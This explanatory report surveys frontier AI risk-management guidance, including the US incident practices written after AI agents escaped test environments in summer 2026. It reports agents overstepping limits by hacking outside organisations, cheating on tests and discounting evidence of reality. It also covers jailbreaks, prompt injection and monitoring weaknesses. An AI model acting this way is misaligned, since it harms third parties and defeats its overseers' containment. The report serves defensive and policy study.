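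The number of mitigations is less informative than the number of documents, because some writers divide their advice more finely. NIST's profile on generative AI supplied 203 mitigations and the British list 170, together 45% of MIT's database. California's SB 1047, a vetoed bill that would have bound developers, supplied ten.

The documents are not independent either. The 2025 edition of the Berkeley profile, which Saeri and colleagues cite, adopted actions from NIST's profile, so one idea can enter the database twice. If 50 guides recommend a list of permitted network addresses, 50 groups may have reached that conclusion separately, or 49 may have copied it from one. Either way, perhaps nobody has tested whether the list keeps an agent contained.

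A database also misses practices that nobody has written down. None of MIT's 23 subcategories deals specifically with containing a model during testing, although agents escaped from several organisations' tests within a year of the paper. A researcher looking for the thinnest subcategories in 2025 would have found conflicts of interest and staged deployment, not containment.

Saeri and colleagues caution that how often a mitigation appears does not necessarily reflect its importance or how many companies use it, and that their taxonomy does not assess the effectiveness or cost of mitigations, or how they interact. CSET's second report has many more references, but Crichton and colleagues explain that the citations beside a step lead to material on how to carry it out and are not evidence for recommending it.

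### What anyone has measured

Bengio and colleagues conclude that evidence on how well risk management practices work in the real world remains limited. Companies report few incidents and disclose very different amounts about their safeguards, so outsiders cannot compare those that use a practice with those that don't. The effect of safety frameworks is also uncertain, because most are recent and no standardised external audit shows whether companies follow them. Bengio and colleagues cite a study that found companies had fulfilled some earlier voluntary commitments much better than others.

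To show that a practice lowers risk, researchers would have to show that the company carries it out, that it changes what the model does or who can use it, that attackers don't find another way, and that less harm follows. Most experiments test only whether the practice changes the model's behavior or who has access. For catastrophes, a reduction in harm may be impossible to observe, since nobody can measure a fall in the number of disasters when there have been none.

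Some technical measures have been tested experimentally. Bengio and colleagues report that removing dangerous material from training data can prevent a model from learning about biological threats. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on filtered text. The models resisted attempts to teach them the missing knowledge through as many as 10,000 steps of further training, and showed no loss of unrelated abilities. But they could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it, for example through a search tool. The experiment therefore supports filtering much less for an agent with internet access than for a model that works from memory. The models were also far smaller than those at the frontier.

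Another measure is a classifier, a separate model that screens what users ask and what the main model answers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's version. In an automated test with 10,000 jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), the classifiers cut the share that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. They also made the model refuse 0.38 percentage points more of ordinary users' requests and raised computing costs by about 24%. Few recommendations come with measurements of both their benefits and their drawbacks, which a company needs to decide whether a measure is worth adopting.

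Even a result this clear does not translate directly into risk. Suppose that each attempt has a 4.4% chance of success and that attempts are independent. The chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in *n* attempts is:

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − 0.044)ⁿ

For 50 attempts this is about 89%. Real attempts are not independent, however. The true figure could be much lower, because a company can close the account after the third suspicious message, or higher, because attackers learn from failure. In a public challenge soon after the test, a few participants got past the classifiers. A recommendation to "use classifiers" therefore also needs to cover monitoring and account closures, or the measured effect may mean little in practice.

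Bengio and colleagues report that in early 2026, attacks on safeguards were succeeding less often than before, but still at a relatively high rate. In one study, putting a harmful request in the past tense was enough to get around safety training.

These results concern techniques that researchers can switch on and off. Governance measures, such as risk committees or whistleblower protections, are much harder to test because few companies build frontier models and none would let researchers randomly assign its board structure. Most of MIT's 831 items are organisational measures like these. The best available evidence on them may be a careful study of whether a committee ever changed a decision.

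### The open problems of 2026

Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, went through risk management stage by stage, from planning to mitigation, and listed what remains unresolved. They sorted the problems by cause:

| Cause of the problem | What would help |
|---|---|
| Scientists or engineers do not agree | Experiments and better measurement |
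| Frontier AI practice conflicts with established risk management | Work between AI developers and risk specialists |
| People agree on what to do but don't do it, or do it badly | Audits, incentives or legal duties |

The second column is an inference from their categories, since they deliberately propose no solutions. It suggests that improving the written guidance would solve only some of the problems. The conflict with established practice arises partly because the main AI standards, including ISO/IEC 42001 and 23894, mostly address systems built for one purpose. A standard for such a system can start from its intended use, but a general-purpose model has thousands of uses, many of which its developer never considered.

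Misuse shows how the causes combine. Ziosi and colleagues find that methods for anticipating it are immature, especially for models whose abilities depend on the tools people connect to them. They also find that most organisations do not systematically list misuse scenarios. The Berkeley researchers wrote clear instructions for such lists in 2022, but four years later these had evidently not made the practice common.

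Mitigation has open problems at four levels: the training data, the model, the system built around it and the wider ecosystem. Ziosi and colleagues point out that a topic may have few listed problems because researchers have explored it too little to say what is wrong, so a short list is not evidence of progress.

### What experts agreed on in 2023

When there is no evidence that a practice works, writers of guidance often rely on expert opinion. The best-known survey is Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues' *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023). (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks.) They invited 92 experts from leading AI companies, universities and civil society, and the 51 who replied rated 50 statements about what the companies should do.

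On average, respondents agreed with all 50 practices. Agreement reached 98%, or all but about one person, for risk assessments before release, tests for dangerous capabilities, third-party audits, restrictions on how people use a model, and red teaming. Enterprise risk management had the highest share of "I don't know" answers, at 26%. The MIT AI Risk Initiative notes that Schuett and colleagues took this to mean that many respondents did not know what it was.

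The survey was useful in 2023 because it showed that people from competing companies and from outside them wanted the same list of things done. It showed much less about whether those things work, because the experts were saying what companies should do, and someone can reasonably favour red teaming without knowing how many dangers it finds. The experts gave up nothing by agreeing, and since they approved of everything, the results do little to help a company with a limited budget choose. Those who declined to reply may have had more doubts. The respondents may also have understood the same terms differently, since Saeri and colleagues found that documents use "red teaming" for different actions carried out by different people.

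Experts can also agree that a practice works when a trial would show that it doesn't. In the 1980s doctors commonly gave heart attack patients drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, which are associated with sudden death. The drugs did suppress them, but in a randomised trial reported in 1989, patients on two of the drugs died more often than patients on a placebo. A test of AI safeguards can mislead in the same way if it measures a model's answers to harmful questions and nobody checks what attackers manage to do.

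### Four grounds for calling a practice best

Informed people can have better or worse grounds for considering a practice the most suitable. From strongest to weakest, the main ones are:

1. **Measured effect.** Someone has compared results with and without the practice, under conditions close to those in which people will use it. Filtering training data and screening with classifiers qualify in part.
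2. **Transfer from another field.** The practice works elsewhere, and the reason it works there also applies to AI. Restricting network access is a good example, because a firewall blocks a connection whether a person or a model opened it.
3. **Expert agreement.** People with relevant knowledge recommend the practice, preferably after judging it separately and giving reasons. Third-party audits had this support in 2023.
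4. **Common use.** Many organisations already do it. Capability thresholds, which nine of the 12 company frameworks contain, have at least this ground.

Transfer from other industries ranks above agreement among experts because it includes a record of results, but that record counts only if the practice would work for the same reason in AI. For example, engineers in other industries use several layers of protection in case one fails. If three filters each stop 90% of attacks and fail independently, one attack in 1,000 gets through all three, but if they all miss the same attacks, one in ten does. Bengio and colleagues note that separately developed AI models can share vulnerabilities because they process information in similar ways. Three filters built on similar models might therefore protect little better than one, and a developer would have to test them together to find out.

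Common use comes last because companies copy one another and tend to adopt what is cheap. It does show that a practice is feasible, which is worth knowing before making it compulsory. For practices meant to manage risks from AI agents, even the evidence from common use is weak. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that developers and governments have converged less on how to manage these risks than on how to manage more established AI risks, and its companion report on managing agent risks describes its findings as exploratory.

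The order has exceptions, since a well-understood method from computer security deserves more trust than a single benchmark result on a small model. A practice's ground also doesn't determine how binding it becomes. A committee could write a verifiable "shall" requirement for a practice supported only by common use, and a company could pass the audit every year without anyone learning whether the practice works. Writers of guidance could make this harder to overlook by printing the ground next to each recommendation, much as the AI Standards Lab marks its experimental measures.

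## US guidance written after the incidents of summer 2026

Accidents reveal which precautions were missing, which surveys and databases of recommendations cannot do. In the summer of 2026, agents that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies were testing escaped their test environments and hacked real organisations, as Johnson (2026) reported in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*.

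One of the victims was Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Vinh Nguyen, formerly chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, writes in *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier’s Future* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026) that agents hacked outside systems to cheat on their tests. Anthropic disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September. It writes in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that it had told the models they were in a simulation, but that a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet and the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Johnson reports that many of the companies' researchers think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have happened over the summer.

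On 16 October, four days after the British institute's statement on best practice, NIST, NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*. NIST took part through its Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

### Ten practices in five stages

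The agencies wrote the ten voluntary practices mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. They say the practices may also apply to companies that deploy such agents.

| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and implement technical controls<br>2. Get the organisation and its staff ready to respond |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity<br>4. Validate and secure the monitors |
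| Respond | 5. Collect, retain and analyse evidence<br>6. Limit the damage and stop the agents |
| Recover | 7. Check and improve the containment before restarting |
| Report | 8. Work with the people and organisations affected<br>9. Notify government<br>10. Share information publicly |

In October, METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress that frontier companies had come to rely almost entirely on AI systems to monitor the models they test, because there is too much data for people to read. Practice 4 addresses this weakness. Johnson reports that the agencies caution against relying on AI alone for this monitoring. The agencies also want executives to be personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project, once staff have informed them of the risks.

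The guidance is not written for organisations whose servers an agent enters. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, objects that it leaves victims dangerously exposed. The objection is partly fair. Practice 8 and an item on receiving reports from outsiders should help victims reach the developer, but both depend on the developer's cooperation, and a victim may not know which developer to call.

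The agencies expect that new technical solutions will "continue to reshape the details of implementation", because the field is changing fast and its methods are still emerging. They therefore organised the text around stages that should outlast any particular tool, since a company will have to detect, stop and report an incident whatever software it uses. They labelled the text version 1.0 and listed areas for future work, including severity scores and using AI to test controls around critical systems.

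### What counts as a control incident

The agencies define an "SI control incident" as an event in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures the operator uses to define the scope of the task or ensure human oversight. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. A near-miss is an event that did not become a control incident but presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

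Some invented cases show where the boundaries lie:

| Event | Classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An agent fixing a program uses another team's password to read its files | Control incident, if significant | Nobody outside the company has to be affected |
| An agent with access to a bank account makes payments that nobody authorised | Control incident | The definition isn't limited to hacking |
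| An attacker hides instructions in a web page, and the agent follows them | Ordinary cybersecurity incident | The attacker directed the action |
| An agent finds a working password for a customer's server, and an engineer stops the run before it uses it | Near-miss | An incident was imminent |

Events like Anthropic's are harder to classify. If a company tells an agent to attack a practice network but has left the internet connection open, an engineer might say that the agent did as instructed. The agencies would probably disagree, since one of their examples is an agent exploiting a misconfiguration that a person introduced by mistake. The definition also covers implicit policies, and any test team would assume that agents should leave strangers' computers alone. But an auditor has no text to compare an implicit policy with, and people can easily claim after the event that one existed.

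The near-miss definition could produce too many reports or too few. Software often tries to contact addresses that a firewall blocks, for instance to look for updates. If a company recorded every blocked connection as a near-miss, the few important ones would be hard to find. But a company could also justify recording none by arguing that no incident had been imminent.

In its own announcement, the NSA (2026) instead describes control incidents as significant actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent. That description might leave out an agent that quietly disabled its own monitoring, which the joint definition clearly includes, and might cover an agent hijacked by an attacker, which the joint definition excludes. Companies that want comparable records should therefore use the joint definition. The NSA also urges every organisation that uses AI to adopt the practices, although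 the document is addressed to a much smaller audience.

### Built on the Cybersecurity Framework

The agencies took much of the structure of their key practices from NIST's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0, released in 2024. Like NIST's AI risk framework, it is voluntary and consists of outcomes sorted by function. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026) lists the Cybersecurity Framework's six functions as Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover. The key practices combine the first three under "Prepare" and keep the names of the others. They also make reporting a separate stage, while the Cybersecurity Framework includes it under Respond.

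Most items end with a code from the framework, such as GV.RM-01, where GV stands for Govern, RM for risk management strategy and 01 for a particular outcome. Cyber Compliance Watch describes that outcome as risk management objectives that the organisation's stakeholders have agreed to. Ten of the 13 items from 1.1 to 2.3 have such codes, and two others cite only NIST's guide to responding to ordinary cyber incidents, Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues' *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (2025).

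The codes keep the text short, and a security team can use them to see which of its existing work applies. A company that already reviews employees' access rights under PR.AA-05 can extend that review to agents instead of creating a new process.

But a code is broader than the item it supports. PR.IR-01, on protecting networks from unauthorised access and use, is listed beside three items. One recommends single-use infrastructure and limits on communication between agents, another concerns ways an agent could persist in a system, and the third is about network access. Security teams usually think of protecting a network as keeping intruders out, while these items are meant to keep an agent in. A company could have excellent evidence for PR.IR-01 and no limits on outgoing connections. The agencies recognise this reversal, explaining that a system or its information is the target in a cybersecurity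 incident, whereas the AI system is the source in a control incident.

### Which items are new

The agencies don't sort their items by novelty, but the preparation stage divides fairly well into three groups.

| Group | Items |
|---|---|
| Carried over from cybersecurity | Give agents only the access they need (1.1)<br>Follow good engineering practices (1.10)<br>Run drills (2.2)<br>Let outsiders report incidents (2.3)<br>Work with independent auditors (2.4) |
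| Adapted | Limit outgoing network access (1.5)<br>Write a policy for responding to defined scenarios, with automatic enforcement (1.6)<br>Be able to stop agents quickly (1.7)<br>Expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses (1.8)<br>Test the controls with people and AI before relying on them (1.9)<br>Score the severity of incidents (2.1) |
| New to AI agents | Restrict communication between agents (part of 1.2)<br>State the task's scope and limits in the agent's instructions (1.3)<br>Restrict channels for copying the model or running it unmonitored (part of 1.4) |

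Companies have long planned for the possibility that an intruder will find a badly configured server. In item 1.8, the agencies adapt this practice by telling developers to expect their own agents to find such servers frequently. An employee who can't open a file usually asks for permission, but an agent may try every other route to it within minutes. Companies therefore need to fix small configuration mistakes before a test begins rather than leave them until the next quarterly review, as they once could.

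Under item 1.9, a company should use AI to attack its own containment controls only where actions beyond the agreed scope could not harm critical systems. Tests of ordinary firewalls would not need this condition, but without it, a test of containment could cause the accident that the controls are meant to prevent.

Item 1.3 is the only one of the 13 that cites no earlier source. It is sensible, because an agent that knows the limits of its task has less excuse for exceeding them. But it also depends more than any other item on the model's good behaviour. An auditor can confirm that the instructions state the limits, but this does not show whether the agent will respect them.

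A developer with one week to prepare for a test should probably start with the carried-over items, because they have been used against human attackers for years and the new items have hardly any track record.

### Auditing "where possible"

Item 1.5 recommends limiting an agent's network access "via a strict allowlist where possible" and routing any access it needs through a monitored gateway. An allowlist is a list of permitted addresses.

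Suppose an auditor visits two companies. The first is testing a coding agent that needs to reach four network addresses, and the company blocks all others. The auditor tries a fifth address and cannot reach it. This part of the audit takes ten minutes.

The second company tests a research agent that has to search the open web. Its engineers say they can't use an allowlist because nobody can predict which sites the agent will need. Instead, they send all traffic through a gateway that records it. The auditor suggests giving the agent a stored copy of several million web pages. The engineers reply that this would cost a lot and make the test less realistic.

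The wording does not make clear whether "possible" means technically possible, affordable or compatible with the purpose of the test. It also does not specify how strict a "strict" list must be, or whether someone must watch the gateway during the test or can read the records afterwards. The auditor can confirm that the second company has a gateway, but not that the company was allowed to go without a list.

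The exception is reasonable. Some tests need internet access, and a rule without exceptions would push companies to ignore it or skip valuable tests. Auditors could check the exception's use more easily if the agencies had also required a written record: "If the team does not use an allowlist, the head of security signs a statement of why, what the team uses instead and who can stop the test." Auditors might still disagree about whether the reason was good enough, but they would know what it was and who had accepted it.

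### Auditing a severity score

In item 2.1, the agencies tell organisations to establish clear indicators, criteria and severity scoring for control incidents and near-misses. But the agencies also list incident severity scores as an area for future work, so organisations have to score incidents before there is an agreed scale.

An agent might leave its test environment, enter another firm's server, read one unimportant file and stop. Company A, which scores incidents from 1 to 5 by the damage they cause, would give this incident a 1. Company B, which uses the same scale to score how badly its controls failed, would give it a 4. Both would have applied their written criteria correctly, so an auditor would have to pass both.

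The difference matters because, according to the agencies, whether some practices apply may depend on severity. Each company's choice of scale therefore influences which practices it has to take seriously. For example, if Company A reports only incidents that score 3 or more, it does not report an event that Company B would report the same day.

Scales for ordinary cyber incidents can understate how serious it is for a developer to lose control of an AI agent. US-CERT's *NCISS Incident Scoring Demo*, a government tool, uses categories such as functional impact and recommends that organisations adjust the options and values to their own needs. If a developer lost control of an agent but the affected server kept working, the incident would get a low score for functional impact. Anyone writing a common scale will have to decide how to weigh the harm done, the harm that could have followed and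 the degree of control lost.

Until there is a common severity scale, companies could at least record the facts behind each score: what the agent did, which controls failed, how long it took someone to notice and who was affected. Others could later use those facts to rescore old incidents on the common scale, which they couldn't do if the record only said "severity 2".

### Three months instead of a year

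The agencies published the practices about three months after the incidents began, which is fast for NIST. NIST released the draft of its cyber incident guide on 3 April 2024 and the final version exactly a year later.

NIST's guidance on misuse took longer still. An executive order of October 2023 gave the agency 270 days to write guidelines for powerful models, and in July 2024 it published a first draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1). The draft set developers seven objectives, including anticipating misuse, protecting models from theft, measuring the risk and managing it before release. NIST published a second draft in January 2025, days before a new president revoked the order, and took comments on it until March. The guidance was still a draft then, almost eight months after the first version, and it is unclear whether NIST ever finished it.

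The comparison is somewhat unfair to AI 800-1, which had the harder task of explaining how to estimate the chance that someone would use a model for, say, a biological weapon. No older field had a method for that, whereas the key practices could cite the Cybersecurity Framework for most of their items and postpone the severity scale. The two texts also cover different dangers. AI 800-1 is about people who use a model to do harm, while the definition of a control incident excludes anything an attacker directed. Even a finished AI 800-1 would probably have done little to prevent the summer's incidents.

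NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) says that future work includes updating the cyber incident guide and exploring new resources for model developers. If the next revision takes as long as the last one, companies will need something to use in the meantime, and guidance written quickly can serve that purpose.

### Australia's narrower text

The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber security and signals intelligence agency, posted *Securing AI testing environments* (2026) on 12 November. It covers tests of what AI can do in cyber attack and defence, particularly where an agent can run code or use tools, passwords or networks, or where testers have weakened the model's safeguards. Its main audience is the senior leaders who authorise such tests. It leaves agents in everyday operation to a companion publication.

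Much of the Australian guidance matches the American text. Both recommend limiting permissions, preparing to stop a test and learning from incidents. Some of the Australian advice is easier to check. Item 1.7 of the American text recommends building ways to terminate an agent, whereas one of the Australian key actions is to test the emergency shutdown, so an auditor can request the date and result of the last test. The Australian guidance also recommends short-lived credentials that operators can revoke quickly, so an agent that keeps a copy of a password can do little with it once it has expired.

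The US text lists instructions to the agent among the technical controls in item 1.3, while the Australian text cautions against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. The two are compatible, since the US text lists nine other controls, but the warning is worth writing down because instructions are the easiest control to add and a hurried team may stop there.

The American text is broader than the Australian one. It applies to training as well as testing, covers harms outside computing, such as unauthorised payments, and includes a stage for reporting. The Australian publication covers planning for incidents, but none of its four key actions concerns telling victims, the government or the public.

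Britain, the United States and Australia all published on this subject within about a month. Their agreement is only weak evidence that the measures work, because all three governments were responding to the same few events.

### Preparing for the last failure

Guidance that follows an accident may prepare people mainly for that accident. The technical controls in the key practices would have been very useful in July 2026, but less so if the next serious failure involved, for example, an AI purchasing agent with legitimate access to a company's bank account. The bank would be on the allowlist, and the agent would not need to escape from anything. The definition of a control incident covers unauthorised payments, but the guidance includes few detailed controls against them.

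Known incidents are also a biased sample, because somebody had to notice them. If there really were hundreds of other escapes, the known ones probably came disproportionately from companies with better monitoring and from agents that didn't try to hide. Advice based on them may miss failures that are harder to detect.

Writers of guidance had little to draw on before the summer of 2026. Neither the British list of 2023 nor MIT's database had a heading for containing a model during testing. Johnson reports that, according to security experts, the companies' test environments had lacked adequate technical controls and outside monitoring tools. The incidents showed this gap more clearly than any earlier survey of experts had.

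The government had begun preparing for AI incidents before then. In June 2024 CISA ran a four-hour exercise in which more than 50 AI experts from government and industry responded to a simulated incident. On 14 May 2026, weeks before the first escapes, more than 400 people attended NIST's workshop on incident management, which covered harm from unintended actions as well as attacks on AI systems. So officials already knew that agents might act on their own. The incidents seem to have made the work more urgent and proved that well-funded companies lacked basic precautions.

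On balance, it was right to write the guidance after the incidents rather than wait for a complete theory of how agents fail. Several items are useful whatever fails next, including a response policy, a quick way to stop an agent, drills and a channel for outside reports. The near-miss definition is the best protection against preparing only for the last accident, since companies can learn from many near-misses before a new kind of accident happens. This only works if companies record near-misses and share what they find, and if the next version of the guidance incorporates those findings.

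### Early signs of uptake

There is little sign so far that developers have adopted the practices. Hale's *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (2026) summarised them for readers in industrial security within three days. *Applying CAISSI Super Intelligence Incident Readiness Guidance to OT*, by the security vendor Nozomi Networks, matches inventory, anomaly detection and network visibility to the practices. (OT is operational technology, the computers that run factories and power stations.) The Nozomi paper shows that a vendor expects customers to care about the guidance, but not that any frontier developer has changed a test because of it.

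Developers began some of the changes the guidance recommends before the agencies published it. Item 2.4 recommends working with independent external auditors. On 15 October, the day before publication, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors in November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), but Nguyen had reported its commitment to such access in September.

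Nguyen also questions how independent such evaluators are. AI companies have often paid them for testing, and have hired away their staff with better pay. Nguyen wants the companies to disclose the funding and its terms, and to finance reviews through a separate non-profit. An auditor checking item 2.4 would need to know at least who pays the evaluator and who can stop it from publishing.

Others doubt that voluntary practices are enough. Two days before the agencies published their guidance, Senators Cantwell and Rounds urged the administration to make federal safety standards and independent testing mandatory (Johnson, 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*). Nguyen proposes that Congress authorise a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body with legal authority to set rules, certify evaluators and enforce standards. Notifying the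 government (Practice 9) remains voluntary at federal level, though some state laws require incident reports.

Two months is a short time to judge whether developers have adopted the practices. A developer that has adopted them could show it by publishing its severity scale or by reporting a near-miss that outsiders would not otherwise have heard about.

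## Two attempts to speed up standards: NIST's zero drafts and a standard revised every quarter

The three US agencies could publish their incident practices within about three months partly because they did not have to win a vote, whereas a formal standard has to pass several. Two projects have tried to produce standards faster. NIST writes complete drafts for standards bodies to start from. A private company, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), revises its own standard every quarter without going through a standards body.

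### What a zero draft replaces

NIST started its Zero Drafts pilot in March 2025 in response to two complaints that are hard to address together: AI standards take too long, and too few kinds of people help to write them. The process has five steps:

1. NIST proposes topics and asks the public which ones should come first.
2. For each topic it selects, it publishes an outline and collects comments.
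3. It writes a full draft, then revises it after more comments.
4. It submits the text to INCITS/AI, the committee that represents the United States in SC 42.
5. INCITS/AI decides whether to propose the text as a new project, and SC 42 decides whether to accept it. From then on the usual procedure applies.

A zero draft mainly saves the time that a committee's experts would spend writing. If the text is good enough, the committee may also be able to skip a round of comments and the final vote, which would cut the time for ballots and comments from the usual 38 weeks to 24. But delegates who had no part in NIST's draft can still reopen debate on any sentence of it.

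NIST's zero drafts project does not speed up later editions of a standard. In *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation*, Amironesei and Dunietz (2026) explain that NIST does not expect to maintain the text after submitting it and will be "just one voice among many" on the committees. SC 42 would have to make any revision at its normal pace.

### Eighteen months so far

| Step | Date | Time since launch |
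|---|---|---|
| Launch of the pilot | March 2025 | |
| Outline on testing | July 2025 | 4 months |
| Extended outline on documentation | 12 September 2025 | 6 months |
| First full draft on documentation | Late July 2026 | 16 months |
| End of comments on that draft | 16 September 2026 | 18 months |

The date of the extended outline comes from Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology opened consultation for proposed zero draft*, and the end date of the comment period comes from ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026).

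The longest gap was the ten and a half months between the outline on documentation and the full draft. All the ballots and comment periods at ISO and IEC together would take less time. If NIST had submitted the draft on the day comments closed, voting under the default timetable would have ended in June 2027, 27 months after the pilot began. The logging standard took about as long to go from new project to final draft by the ordinary route, not counting the preparation it must also have needed. ISO and IEC measure a project's age from the date they accept it, so their figures will not include NIST's months of work.

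NIST said the next version might be the final one. The project page, last updated on 30 July, lists no submission to INCITS/AI, and it is unclear whether NIST has revised the draft since September.

The pilot may widen participation more than it speeds up standards. Anyone could email NIST about the draft, whereas joining an ISO committee requires membership of a national delegation and a lot of time. NIST also asked commenters to disclose any use of AI assistants, because it wanted experience that it could not easily get from an assistant.

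### A testing standard without tests

NIST chose testing and the documentation of datasets and models as the pilot's two topics. It set aside two others for a possible extension: a common vocabulary for the parts of AI systems and the people who build them, and technical measures, such as watermarks, against the risks of synthetic content. None of the four topics concerns the containment of agents.

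NIST plans to put test methods in an appendix to the testing draft rather than prescribe them, because methods are changing too quickly and some are immature (*Outline*, 2025). The main text would define terms and help organisations work out what they need to test. For example, verification checks whether a system meets its specification, while validation checks whether it meets the needs of a particular use. A hospital's triage model would pass verification but fail validation if it answered within two seconds, as the contract requires, but led nurses to worse decisions.

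Shared terms would help, and a text like this would last longer than a list of current benchmarks. But two laboratories could both follow it, choose different tests and reach opposite conclusions about the same model. The outline partly prepares readers for this by warning that many results will be probabilities and will hold only for a limited time.

A year after the outline, NIST's project page still listed no full draft on testing. Meanwhile, the agency published a separate document, the TEVV-Athlon Framework (TEVV stands for testing, evaluation, verification and validation), and took comments on it until 6 October. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes it as a four-stage method that organisations use to design their own assessments, so it too leaves the choice of tests to them.

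### One field of the documentation template

The documentation draft is much more concrete. It contains one template for datasets and one for models, with 15 main fields in total. Two are required, three are recommended and ten are optional. The required fields only identify the dataset or model, so a company could conform to the basic model template without publishing any test results.

Amironesei and Dunietz kept the basic templates loose to suit everyone, and added stricter "default profiles". These adapt a general text to a particular setting, as the profiles of NIST's risk framework do. A profile can add fields or make a main field compulsory, but cannot relax the template. Anyone who claims conformity has to state whether they conform to the basic template or a specific profile, and a buyer should check which.

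The field for risk and impact analyses covers known vulnerabilities, risks and impacts, together with the evidence for them. In the default profiles, its status depends on whether anyone has publicly documented harm and traced it to this dataset or model, or to a similar one.

| | Dataset | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Publicly documented harm | Required | Recommended |
| No publicly documented harm | Optional | Optional |
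| Provider leaves the field empty despite documented harm | Cannot claim conformity | Can still claim conformity |

Suppose a developer releases a new coding model after newspapers have reported that an agent running on the previous version broke into strangers' servers. Because the harm is public and the models are similar, the default profile recommends a risk analysis, but it doesn't require one. The developer can therefore leave the field empty and still correctly announce that its documentation conforms to the profile. If the harm had come from a dataset, the profile would have required the analysis, and the announcement would have been false.

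Stricter wording may be justified for datasets, since illegal images in one can affect every model trained on it. For frontier models, though, the condition is a bigger problem than the verb because it depends on harm that has already happened. The first model able to help someone make a biological weapon would have no record of such harm, and two auditors could disagree about whether an older chatbot with a record of other harms counts as "similar". A better condition for these models would be a finding in the developer's own tests.

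Others can fix this without revising the standard. An industry group could write a frontier profile that always requires the analysis. A certification scheme can also require any field that the standard only recommends, as Amironesei and Dunietz point out in a footnote. Profiles may be the fastest part of the project, because they don't need an ISO vote.

The draft has a larger gap that profiles are less suited to fill. It covers models but not the systems around them, such as the classifiers that screen a model's answers. CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance* reports that this advocacy group, after seeing the outline, asked NIST for clearer advice on documenting whole systems. NIST left the subject to future work, saying that documentation practices for systems are less mature and that there is little literature to build on. That follows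 its policy of standardising only what is ready. But customers use systems, and a document about the model alone can make a product look safer or more dangerous than it is.

### AIUC-1 and what its certificate covers

AIUC-1 is a standard for these systems, or at least those that contain agents. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* describes AIUC as a venture-backed start-up that launched the standard in 2025, with more than 50 controls in six areas, from security to effects on society. The audit firm Sensiba, which offers AIUC-1 audits, reports that AIUC developed it with the research organisation MITRE, the Cloud Security Alliance and a Stanford laboratory. Sensiba also says that more than 250 security leaders from large companies back the standard, and that it is updated every quarter to reflect new research and real incidents.

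AIUC described how certification works in its July 2026 *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. Outside auditors accredited by AIUC check the controls. AIUC tests the agent, reviews the material and issues the certificate. One of the auditors is BSI, which also certifies companies against ISO/IEC 42001.

The certificate covers a specific system or product. According to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, a page by a vendor of customer-service agents, certification takes roughly four to ten weeks and lasts 12 months, as long as technical tests take place at least every three months.

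AIUC illustrates the controls with an agent that might pay an unauthorised refund. The company must show that the agent can use only approved tools, has a transaction limit, and leaves a record of every tool call. A tester then tries to make the agent exceed its authority, for example by asking for $5,000 when the limit is $100. Little AI guidance is more actionable than this, and two auditors would probably agree on the result.

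Other parts are weaker. Zeltser warns that a company can satisfy some of the controls on safety and society with documentation alone. The release of 15 July 2026 also made some controls optional, including mechanisms for people to intervene in what an agent does, so a buyer cannot tell from the certificate alone whether anyone checked them. Yet the US and Australian governments both consider the ability to stop an agent essential during tests.

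The company being certified has a lot of influence over the scope. Zeltser found that AIUC-1 did not define "AI agent", so the vendor decided what counted as one and which one to submit. A vendor could certify a simple agent that answers questions, then advertise the certificate alongside a different agent that moves money. In July AIUC proposed a definition of "AI agent" to the Financial Stability Board.

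### Quarterly revisions and annual certificates

A certificate can fall behind a standard that changes every three months. Suppose a company is certified on 1 August 2026 under the July release. If AIUC keeps to its schedule, it will publish four more releases before the certificate expires. Unless AIUC requires certificate holders to adopt each one, an auditor may not check a control added in October until the following summer.

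AIUC can update the technical tests sooner, by adding a new attack to the next quarterly round. Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest results, since the certificate reflects only the annual audit. They should also ask which release the auditor used. AIUC similarly recommends that financial institutions record the version of the criteria, the date of the tests and any unresolved findings.

Changes to the product may matter more than changes to the standard. A vendor that replaces the underlying model in November is selling a different agent from the one the auditor saw in August, even if the name is the same. AIUC advises banks to reassess the affected controls after a change of model, tools, permissions or safeguards. A certificate would be worth more if it lapsed automatically when the vendor made such a change without retesting.

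### Speed and consent

| | NIST's zero drafts | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | First full draft after 16 months; no standard yet | New release every quarter |
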